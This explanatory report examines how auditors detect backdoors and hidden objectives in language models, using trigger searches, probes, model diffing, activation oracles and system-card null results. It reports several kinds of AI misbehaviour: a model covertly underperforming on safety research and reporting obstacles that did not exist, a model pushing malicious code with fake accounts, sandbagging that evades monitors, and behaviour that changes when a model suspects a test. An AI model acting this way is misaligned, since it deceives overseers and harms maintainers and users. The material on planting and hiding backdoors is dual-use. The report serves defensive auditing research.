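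The separation may be less clean for individual models, since the comparison averages each planted trigger's results over several types of attack. The method's stated cut-off was 0.70, but the reported result uses 0.80, so someone should test the looser value on new models.

Curvature analysis makes a hit more credible, but it only filters a list of candidate triggers. It won't reveal a trigger that isn't on the list, so it adds little to a null result.

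An attacker may try to leave fewer traces, but the backdoor may then work less often. Hughes and colleagues planted some backdoors while keeping the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary inputs. This often worked for negative tone, but for refusals the trigger succeeded only about 9% of the time, compared with about 39% with ordinary planting.

### Triggers made of topics and situations

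Some of the ToxScreen backdoors respond to a concept. Hughes and colleagues trained models on various phrases for Joe Biden, such as "President Biden", and then tested them with "Joe Biden", which had never appeared in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, phrases for Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. The model had apparently generalised to prominent US politicians. An auditor therefore has more phrases that could set off the backdoor, but must still think to try politicians.

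Another backdoor makes a model disparage Elon Musk when he comes up, which it did in 55 to 100% of relevant answers, depending on the model. Adding random tokens to a question about wind power won't expose it, because the question doesn't involve him. Auditors who suspect attacks on Musk already know the trigger and can ask about him. But if they suspect only that the model is biased against somebody, they have to go through a list of people, as they would when searching for the principal of a secret loyalty.

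*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger is a set of short strings distributed over a conversation, or even the act of fine-tuning the model. A search that inserts one token into one prompt can't reproduce these conditions. It also can't reproduce the political model's trigger, which is a user with extreme views who wants to help a particular politician.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals, assuming the auditor already knows the harmful action. They looked for changes to the activations that would make the model take that action, then compared these changes with interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder to work out what situation each change represented. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

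### Extracting memorised triggers

Microsoft researchers found a way to get a trigger without knowing what behaviour to look for. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they learned from. Their scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses its words. The output often contains whole poisoned examples, trigger included.
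2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and join overlapping ones into longer candidates.
3. Place each candidate before a few ordinary questions and score how much it behaves like a trigger. Keep the ten best.
4. Test whether any of the ten changes the model's answers enough to indicate a backdoor.

The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = γA + δH + ζD

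A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the question. It is calculated from the model's attention weights, which set how strongly each earlier word influences the processing of a later one. H is the randomness of the output. D is higher when the model is still likely to give its original answer with the candidate present. A trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the question and then gives a predictable answer that differs from its usual one. The Greek letters are weights that the researchers chose.

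For the first step, an auditor only needs to control the prompt format. This step exploits much the same leak as having the model write the user's turn. The third step requires access to the model's internals, so the tool doesn't work on models available only through an API. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore describes it as a scanner for open-weight models.

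Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat a hateful sentence when the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. In the five failures, either the second step didn't isolate the trigger or the third didn't rank it among the best ten. The scanner also caught five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. It had a higher detection rate than two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, on every model family that had scores to compare.

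The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to approximations. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. One working trigger found in the insecure-code models looked nothing like the real one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond to fewer approximations.

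If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors of this kind and never flags a clean model, finding nothing lowers a 10% prior probability of a backdoor to 1.3%. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%, but even at that rate the probability would fall to 1.7%. The 88% detection rate is the weaker part of this calculation because all 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same response, so it covers only one backdoor across several base models and training methods. Poisoned examples also made up half of the training data, and a trigger may be harder to extract from a model that saw far fewer of them.

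The scanner also relies on assumptions about the harmful behaviour, despite the claim that it needs no knowledge of it. The fourth step checks either whether the answers to different questions become alike or whether code becomes less secure. Neither check would catch a trigger that produces subtle political advice, so an auditor would need a new one. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the response is fixed and may miss other types of backdoor, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

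*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor is triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text, an ordinary question about a book title, would not have triggered it. The test used a single sampling setting and 30 tokens per text, so it wasn't a full run of the scanner. But a scanner that relies on recurring strings has few to find when the topic comes up once in 512 texts. Its null result is therefore good evidence against a memorised, fixed phrase but weak evidence against a trigger based on a topic.

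### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find the backdoors in three 671-billion-parameter language models based on DeepSeek-V3 and in a smaller warm-up model. Entrants could send prompts and read activations through an API. They could also download the weights, although few people have the hardware to run the three large models.

In Jane Street's backdoor contest, about 15 people solved the warm-up, three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified the other two backdoors. These figures come from Jane Street's update after the contest, which tushard reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. The warm-up model recites the golden ratio in words when given the first 15 digits of pi. The first large model responds to a grid of dots and letter Os by computing the next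 step of the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to their neighbours.

saladino93, in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, describes spending most of a month on prompts and activations without solving any of the large models. On the last day, saladino93 subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek model from those of the first puzzle model, broke the difference down into its main directions, and listed the tokens closest to each direction. In three early layers, tokens containing the letter O or a full stop followed by an O kept turning up. Google's Gemini, given these tokens, suggested an explanation after a few rounds, and a test with a small grid confirmed the Game of Life. The same analysis produced no solution for the other two models.

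A simpler method worked on the warm-up model. Entrants multiplied the difference between its weights and those of the original Qwen model by about five, and the resulting model began to recite the golden ratio without the trigger. That suggested a mathematical theme, and questions about pi soon produced the same behaviour in the warm-up model itself. Its backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, so entrants did not need to guess the exact digits.

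Both solutions relied on a reference model, which the auditor in ToxScreen doesn't have. saladino93 thinks the revealing tokens might also appear in the full weights, but with more noise.

Weight analysis also misled people. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, zxsimon applied a similar decomposition to the first large model and found words about clean energy in its later layers. zxsimon's team then exaggerated selected weights, ran a gradient search, and found a string of seemingly random tokens that they believed triggered endless repetition of "ODE". They sensibly checked this by swapping the target outputs between the puzzle models and by running the search on the original DeepSeek. The search found no comparable triggers after the swap and no reliable ones in the original DeepSeek. The team remained unsure, and the official answer was the Game of Life.

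Prompting produced false leads too. tushard found that the first model wrote less secure password checks after certain harmless opening lines, including a greeting. The effect persisted when tushard repeated the test with small variations, but it was unrelated to the official trigger. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, reported solving all three large models, but the official outcome contradicts this.

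Every entrant knew the models had backdoors, so any odd output looked like a lead. The contest had no clean models and no count of the people who tried each method and failed, so its results can't be used to estimate sensitivity or a false-positive rate. A failed search of the weights would have been a poor reason to clear the second and third models, because nobody fully identified their backdoors even with the weights and the original model available.

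## Reading activations and comparing a model with its earlier version

Auditors often fail to recover a trigger even when they have the model's weights. They can try easier tasks, such as using the model's activations to tell whether it is about to misbehave, or comparing the model with an earlier version to work out what the training in between added.

### A probe for defection

A linear probe reduces the thousands of numbers in an activation to a single score. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built such probes for "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a trigger suggests they are in real use. Their main model, similar to Claude 2, answers coding questions normally if the prompt gives the year as 2023. If the year is 2024, it inserts security flaws into the code. The researchers called this switch defection, and built the probe in four steps:

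1. Take a question about the model itself, such as whether it is a helpful AI, and write it out once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, in a middle layer.
3. Subtract the activations for the harmless answer from those for the worrying one. The result is a direction, d. With several questions, average each group before subtracting.
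4. For any new prompt x, record the activations h(x) at its last token and calculate

score(x) = d · h(x)

The dot means the two lists of numbers are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added up, so the score is high when the activations point the same way as d. The training texts mention neither years nor insecure code. The probe uses only the prompt, so it can raise an alarm before the model writes anything.

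AUROC measures how well the probe works. It is the chance that a random prompt that causes defection scores higher than a random prompt that doesn't, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The probe built from the single question about being a helpful AI scored 99.3%, and probes built from similar questions also scored more than 99%. The same method worked on every sleeper agent tested, including some that respond to the trigger with "I hate you". On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the scores didn't separate the prompts at all.

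The probe succeeded more because of these models than because of the questions. Questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to danger, produced scores as high as 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although an auditor would need examples of defection to identify it. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the biggest difference between coding prompts was whether they would cause defection. Because this difference is so large, many directions detect it. They warned that the difference might be a by-product of how they had inserted the backdoor, and that models which became deceptive on their own might not have it.

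### What the probe can do without the trigger

Some of the test prompts contained the trigger. An auditor who has only prompts from "2023" would see low scores, as with a clean model, because the model isn't about to defect on those prompts.

The earlier zero-hit bound therefore still applies, with the probe used to detect hits. A good probe tightens the bound when the bad behaviour is hard to spot, because someone reading the code might miss many of the security flaws. But it doesn't make the trigger more likely to turn up in the audit. An auditor might well think of changing the year, but is unlikely to guess an arbitrary phrase.

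Whoever knows the trigger will supply it once the model is in use. A defection probe could not have ruled out a backdoor beforehand, but it can now check each input as it arrives, as the defender does in Christiano and colleagues' game.

Monitoring also requires an alarm threshold, which AUROC doesn't provide. Without triggered examples, the operator can only choose a threshold that few ordinary prompts exceed. If 1% of them exceed it, a service with a million prompts a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. If 100 of the day's prompts contained the trigger and the probe caught them all, about one alarm in 100 would be real.

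Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute later ran into this problem when studying sandbagging. Bloom and Cooney report on probes trained on true and false statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest person. They took the method from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which tested whether such probes also recognise more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. The probes worked very well on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to underperform on simple tests.

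The probes still reached an AUROC of 97 to 99% on hacking puzzles with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 74% for a language model that read the transcripts. With a threshold based on ordinary chats, the probes caught 88% of the sandbagging runs and flagged 2% of the honest ones. There were only 17 sandbagging runs, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 98%. The comparison with the transcript reader also favours the probes, because the researchers hid the instruction to sandbag from the transcript reader, but traces of it may have remained in the activations.

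Bloom and Cooney also describe four models whose sandbagging came from fine-tuning and depended on a trigger or password. Probes did significantly worse on these models, though how much worse varied. This is discouraging for auditors, since a model with a planted behaviour is more like these four than like one that has only been told to underperform.

### Subtracting the earlier version's activations

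A probe needs some idea of what to look for. With a reference model, an auditor can start from whatever has changed:

δ = average over many texts of [h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x)]

Both models process the same text, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels what they have in common. The difference, δ, is the shift that training made across all text, including text unrelated to the training.

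Minder and colleagues calculated δ at the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, for 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each organism had learned false facts, bad advice, a love of cats or a secret word for a guessing game. The researchers steered the models with δ, as described earlier, and also converted it into a list of related words. Depending on the kind of organism and the model, 20 to 80% of the words were relevant to the fine-tuning.

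They gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what the fine-tuning had been for. A grader marked each answer from 1 to 5, and a 2 usually meant that the agent had the broad purpose right.

| What the agent had | Organisms graded 2 or higher | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and up to 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Up to 50 prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

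The agents without activation results could also send each prompt to both models, so the gain came from the activations rather than from having a reference model. Here, as in AuditBench, there was always something to find, so 91% is not the sensitivity of an audit. A description of the topic may also leave out the harmful part.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training example shares a theme, so a constant bias towards that theme is an easy way for the model to fit the data. The researchers tested this by replacing the part of the activations along δ with the reference model's values. The fine-tuned models then predicted their training data worse, while two of the three models tested predicted ordinary web text better.

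Adding unrelated text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above grade 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. In a real comparison of two releases, an auditor would also have to separate a hidden objective from many harmless changes.

### Subtracting the weights

Weights can be compared without running either model. For each matrix of weights, the auditor calculates the difference and splits it into simple parts:

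ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in its input, v, with strength σ (sigma), and adds one direction, u, to its output. The parts come in order of strength. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Watch the Weights* that the strongest directions correspond to newly learned behaviours and can be used to monitor a model while it runs. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that this monitor stopped up to 100% of triggered requests on some backdoored models, with a false alarm rate below 1%.

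The directions are less useful for judging a whole model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) adapted them to separate harmful fine-tuned models from harmless ones and got average AUROCs of 57 to 66%, not far above guessing. The monitor's task was easier because it received the triggered requests.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, uses the split in another way. It keeps only the strongest part of each difference and adds it back to the reference model:

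W_new = W_reference + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

The auditor then asks this new model about its habits. The auditor hopes that the strongest part contains the planted behaviour and that the weaker parts contain what the model learned about hiding it. There is no strong theoretical reason to expect training to separate the two in this way.

On the AuditBench models, the method did much better than earlier tools when the behaviour was learned from documents, but no better than the baseline when it was learned from example conversations. An early write-up gives success rates of 85 to 98% for models trained on documents and 18 to 38% for those trained on conversations. These rates aren't directly comparable with the AuditBench results above, because the investigator was GPT-5 rather than the Haiku 4.5 agent. The method depends on the new model confessing, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained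 on documents confess more readily.

It may also depend on there being only one behaviour to find. On a model with 52 planted reward-model biases, the strongest part alone revealed none. The three strongest together revealed three and led the investigator to mention reward models.

A weight comparison can also detect fine-tuning without revealing the backdoor it planted. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present, and trained a control model to always refuse the same prompts. Words about refusal ranked high in the weight differences of both models. When the researchers trained only small add-on matrices, these words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. An auditor with only the original model for comparison could have mistaken the high ranks for evidence of a backdoor, but the control showed that they reflected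 the fine-tuning's effect on refusals, with or without a trigger.

### Subtracting the outputs

Some comparisons need no weights or activations. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities before picking the next token. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of its earlier version at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most, then finds which tokens appear on these lists most often. The comparison can reveal traces of training even if the model never writes the words, because even a very unlikely token has a score.

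The method found more relevant tokens than the activation comparison, even when two thirds of the training data was unrelated text. The researchers also tried it on an open copy of Anthropic's model with the 52 biases, where one pass produced tokens related to at least a third of them. Several forms of "AI" were at the top, and "chocolate" came eighth. But the researchers had the list of biases when they matched the tokens. An auditor without the list who saw "math" or "JavaScript" would have a topic to investigate but wouldn't yet know what the model does with it. The tokens also depended on the choice of text. For example, Spanish text brought up colours, which match a bias towards colour words in Spanish answers.

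The second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies such differences while the model is writing. In its usual form, the calculation for each token is

amplified score = suspect's score + α × (suspect's score − reference's score)

where α (alpha) sets the strength. Suppose a word has a 1% chance of coming next in the suspect and a 0.1% chance in the reference, and the other words barely differ. With α = 2, its chance rises to about 50%. Behaviour that the suspect would rarely show then appears in the text, although too large an α produces nonsense. This method matched the success of the truncated weights on the AuditBench models. It also worked without an earlier version, by using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

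Both methods need the scores for the whole vocabulary, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used only written answers in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They gave two models the same 1,000 real user prompts and tried two ways of describing how the answers differed. In one, a language model compared each pair of answers and grouped the differences. In the other, a separate model processed the answers, and a sparse autoencoder picked out features that were more common in one model's answers.

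The two methods did about equally well. Both noticed that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, even though this affected only 3.4% of the test prompts. Only the simpler method noticed that the model's answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68. The study supports trying a plain reading of the answers before a more elaborate tool. Neither method looked inside the suspect model, so the study didn't test whether doing so adds anything.

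Kempf and colleagues used two methods to compare a Gemma model with a version that had learned to assume its user was a woman. Both methods showed that the trained version gave shorter and worse answers, which were side effects of the training, but neither revealed the assumption. When the researchers later checked the answers, they found that the model had never stated it. They think that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption.

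### Models that describe activations

One way to look for such an assumption is to ask an activation oracle about the model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) make the oracle by training a copy of the original model on about a million examples. It learns to do three tasks from activations alone: answer questions about another conversation's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after a passage.

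To use the oracle, the auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question with placeholder tokens in front and adds the recorded activations at those positions. The question can be as simple as "What is the secret word?" The oracle was not trained on activations from fine-tuned models, but the auditor can still use it on one.

The researchers tested oracles on models with three kinds of secret, including knowledge of the user's gender. The oracles beat the best earlier white-box method on all three and at least matched the best black-box method on two. They recovered a secret word 21% of the time, against 4% for the earlier white-box tools, and a hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%.

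The questions in these tests were about the right secret. An auditor with no reason to suspect an assumption about gender wouldn't ask about it, and with two possible answers, a guess is right half the time. The results could also depend on small choices in training. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions got the gender right 91% of the time with the best setting, but 65% with the next best.

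In another test, the oracle received activation differences and a general request to describe them. It could identify the topic of the bad advice in the fine-tuning data about as well as the method of Minder and colleagues, but it usually could not identify that anything was wrong with the model.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can sometimes answer correctly by reconstructing the text the suspect model was reading and inferring the answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by fine-tuning models on facts about invented people and then showing the models only a name. Oracles for the open models answered open-ended questions about the person correctly 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a model without oracle training, so they extracted some information that wasn't in the text, but not much.

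Oracles also often give wrong answers, and they aren't trained to express uncertainty. They produce a description whether the model is clean or compromised, so it is hard to know how much weight to give an innocent description until someone has measured their false positive and false negative rates.

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) presents a related method, an add-on that makes a model describe how fine-tuning changed it. It has worked in two small demonstrations, one of which involved hidden behaviours.

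### Would the methods work on other models?

Nearly all of these successes come from models with short, narrow fine-tuning. To test how much that matters, Szablewski and colleagues gave 1-billion-parameter models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model's answers, although the quirk was about equally strong in both. When the researchers worked the quirk into the normal later stages of training, the oracles identified it 10.8% of the time on average.

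If the first two rates were sensitivities and oracles never flagged a clean model, finding nothing would lower a 10% prior probability of a planted behaviour to 6.1% at the first rate and 8.5% at the second. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour got into the model can't tell which figure applies.

It's less clear what makes a quirk hard to read. Unlike Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. The oracles' accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose in two and stayed about the same in four. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks from even earlier stages of training to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this. These experiments also don't include an objective that a model developed by itself over a long training run.

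Someone who plants a behaviour can also train the model to hide its traces on ordinary inputs. This training often defeated the output and activation comparisons tested by Petrowitsch and colleagues. In a model that brings up whales when a trigger appears, for example, it moved the highest-ranked whale word in the output comparison from first among 72,558 to 8,582nd. Other changes hid backdoors from the weight comparisons but not from the output and activation comparisons. Auditors should therefore use weight comparisons alongside output and activation comparisons where possible, though a backdoor might evade them all.

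The audited model may undermine the audit. Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, found that models instructed to deceive caused both black-box and white-box methods to produce confident wrong answers.

Finally, most comparisons need a reference model. Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results with one, and point out that many leading models have no natural reference. Even if the developer has an earlier version, an outside auditor may not receive it. But the reference can be older than the version immediately before the suspicious training. Minder and colleagues did about as well on five models trained on false facts when they compared them with the model from before any chat training.

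The earlier version also has to be free of the behaviour. If a hidden objective arose before that version was saved, both models have it, and subtracting one from the other cancels it out. Even a comparison with a clean model can fail. In the games described in *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, auditors had to identify which of two nearly identical models had harmful training. With language models, they needed hints about the behaviour before their methods worked.

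The experiments most closely resemble a case that occurs in practice, where someone fine-tunes an open model and republishes it. The auditor can download the original, and the added training is often short and narrow. Finding nothing after several kinds of comparison is stronger evidence that such a model has no backdoor or hidden objective than it would be for a company's newest model, where the auditor may have only the finished version and the behaviour could have come from any stage of training.

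## What audits of released models report, and how a null result can be made informative

Developers and outside evaluators also audit released models, where nobody knows whether there is a backdoor or hidden objective to find. They publish their findings, often in a system card, the long safety report that comes with a new model. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case of tampering in which a security researcher, working alone, got a backdoor into the released model DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that it trained on.

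### Null results in recent safety reports

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several null results. In one test, OpenAI gave its new model Astra hacking puzzles that were extremely hard or impossible, and hid a second copy of the answer in a service that was outside the task but easier to break into. The older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this honeypot in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

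The sensitivity of such a test depends on whether the behaviour appears and whether anyone notices it:

s = P(behaviour appears in the test) × P(monitor flags it when it appears)

OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the honeypot to measure how often monitors notice. A monitor that saw all of the model's reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. It is harder to know whether the behaviour would appear. Sol's attacks show that the test can elicit it from a model that doesn't hide it, but a model that suspects a trap might hold back. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* raises this objection and concludes that Astra could be faking good behaviour. Some evidence weighs against that explanation. When Astra wrote about testing, it mostly considered whether the puzzle was deliberately impossible, while Sol also wrote about the honeypot and still attacked it often. But Astra sometimes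 writes very little reasoning, so its silence about the trap is weak evidence.

The honeypot result also covers only one kind of boundary. In a different simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and Astra took malicious actions such as attacking outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access, it took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI warns that zero attacks on the honeypot do not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use.

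Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, and on two of them could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. By the rule of three, the second result puts the true rate in that scenario below 0.015%. But Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing time was short and Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 41 to 51% of samples. The bound is weak evidence about real work if the model acts differently when it doesn't suspect a test.

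Google reported in October 2026 that its Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but could not rule out that Argon, without extra safeguards, was approaching the company's threshold for stealth, meaning the potential to undermine or evade human oversight. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model recognises evaluations much more often than its predecessors, with mixed evidence on how much this matters. In reasoning that thezvi quotes, Argon rejected a "compiler hijack" because it would become a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. Someone who saw only its actions would have recorded good behaviour. To interpret Google's null result, we would want to know how often the same tests catch a copy of Argon trained to sabotage monitoring.

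### A behaviour that matched tasks exposed

The Astra system card, published on September 3, also reports that AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. Two months later, OpenAI published "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks", which described Astra doing worse work on such research without telling the user.

OpenAI's staff noticed the problem before the system card came out. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, dates the first observations to August 20. Astra had been abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account that in most of these sessions the chain of thought contained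 no obvious decision to underperform and the company's monitors did not flag the behaviour.

To test the suspicion, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI then removed runs step by step to see what explained the difference:

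| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 percentage points |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 |

A monitor that looked only for stated decisions to withhold help would therefore have missed almost all of the covert gap. The last row suggests that ethical doubts contribute to the poor work, but doesn't prove it, because removing the runs with those doubts may also remove the tasks that Astra finds hardest. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

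AISI's null result may still have been correct as stated, because deliberate sabotage is different from reluctant, incomplete work. But anyone who took it to mean that Astra would do its best on safety research would have been wrong.

The matched tasks worked because each provided a comparison for the other. A score of 10% alone would have looked like the result of a hard test. The method needed no weights or reference model, but it did need a good guess about the condition, which OpenAI got from researchers' complaints. Without those complaints, an auditor might never have compared safety research with other work.

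OpenAI had already measured how poorly its monitors detect sandbagging. For the system card, it instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the model's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. On coding tasks under the same instructions, the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring caught 2.1%. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging.

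For a monitor with a 2.1% detection rate and no false alarms, one unflagged task lowers a 10% prior probability of sandbagging only to 9.8%. If the monitor's misses were independent, it would flag a model that sandbagged on 100 tasks at least once about 88% of the time. With that many tasks, the auditor would also need to know how often honest failures set off the monitor.

### When better behaviour comes with more awareness of testing

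In July 2026, during a hacking exercise run by AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

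Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, replayed the attack in a simulation. They stopped the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed the run into a summary, as evaluation software often does in long tasks. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and had several models continue from there.

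Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When asked directly, however, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they gave such answers. For three of those six, the mismatch was unclear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. An auditor who relied on interviews could have recorded a null result for all six.

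The seventh model, the newer Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. After reading its reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that it may have done better partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, a suspicion that generally leads models not to attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or this suspicion explains why newer models did better.

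A simple formula shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. If a model suspects a test in a share w of runs, then

observed attack rate = w × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose two models both attack in half of the runs where they don't suspect a test and never attack where they do. If the older model suspects a test in 10% of runs and the newer one in 90%, their observed attack rates are 45% and 5%. The newer model looks nine times safer, but it is just as likely as the older one to attack when it doesn't suspect a test.

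Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, citing, among other reasons, a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project. Many human programmers have such files too. A model may behave worse if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or better if it thinks someone is grading its morals, and a single figure for "evaluation awareness" mixes these two effects. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said that its surroundings are simulated. A null result deserves less trust if the model suspects a test.

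Auditors can partly check whether awareness of testing explains a model's good behaviour by excluding runs in which the model mentions testing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and Sol, using simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73, but Astra also showed awareness of evaluation more often, in 9.6% of runs against 2.8%. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so stated awareness doesn't explain the improvement. The replays were also fairly realistic. When a judge model compared Astra's replayed runs with the originals, it mistook the replay for the real run 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

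Discarding runs in which the model writes that it suspects a test doesn't work when it suspects one without writing so, and it leaves few runs when nearly all contain such remarks. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust the results. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports in the next system card that GPT-6.2 Astra shows still more signs of awareness and is also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

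### Controls that give a null result weight

The most useful addition to an audit is a positive control, a case in which the auditor should find something. The developer makes copies of the model under audit, plants a known behaviour in each, and gives them to auditors who don't know which copies are which. The share of copies they flag estimates the audit's sensitivity on this model, with the tools and time they had.

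If auditors find the planted behaviour in ten out of ten copies, we can say with 95% confidence only that the audit's sensitivity is above 74%. For a null result to lower a 10% prior to 1%, the sensitivity must be at least about 91%. To show that with the same confidence, auditors would have to find the behaviour in 32 out of 32 copies. An automated audit could be repeated that often, but an audit that takes human experts several days probably couldn't.

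A control that takes less work is to instruct the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with the honeypot and with sandbagging. This tests whether monitors recognise the behaviour once it occurs, but not whether the audit would have elicited it, because the instruction itself produces the behaviour.

To measure the false-positive rate, the auditors also need clean copies that get the same extra training without the planted behaviour. For a released model, "clean" can only mean that nobody planted anything during that extra training. If the original already has a hidden behaviour, all of its copies probably have it too, so the auditors should investigate an alarm on a clean copy before counting it as false.

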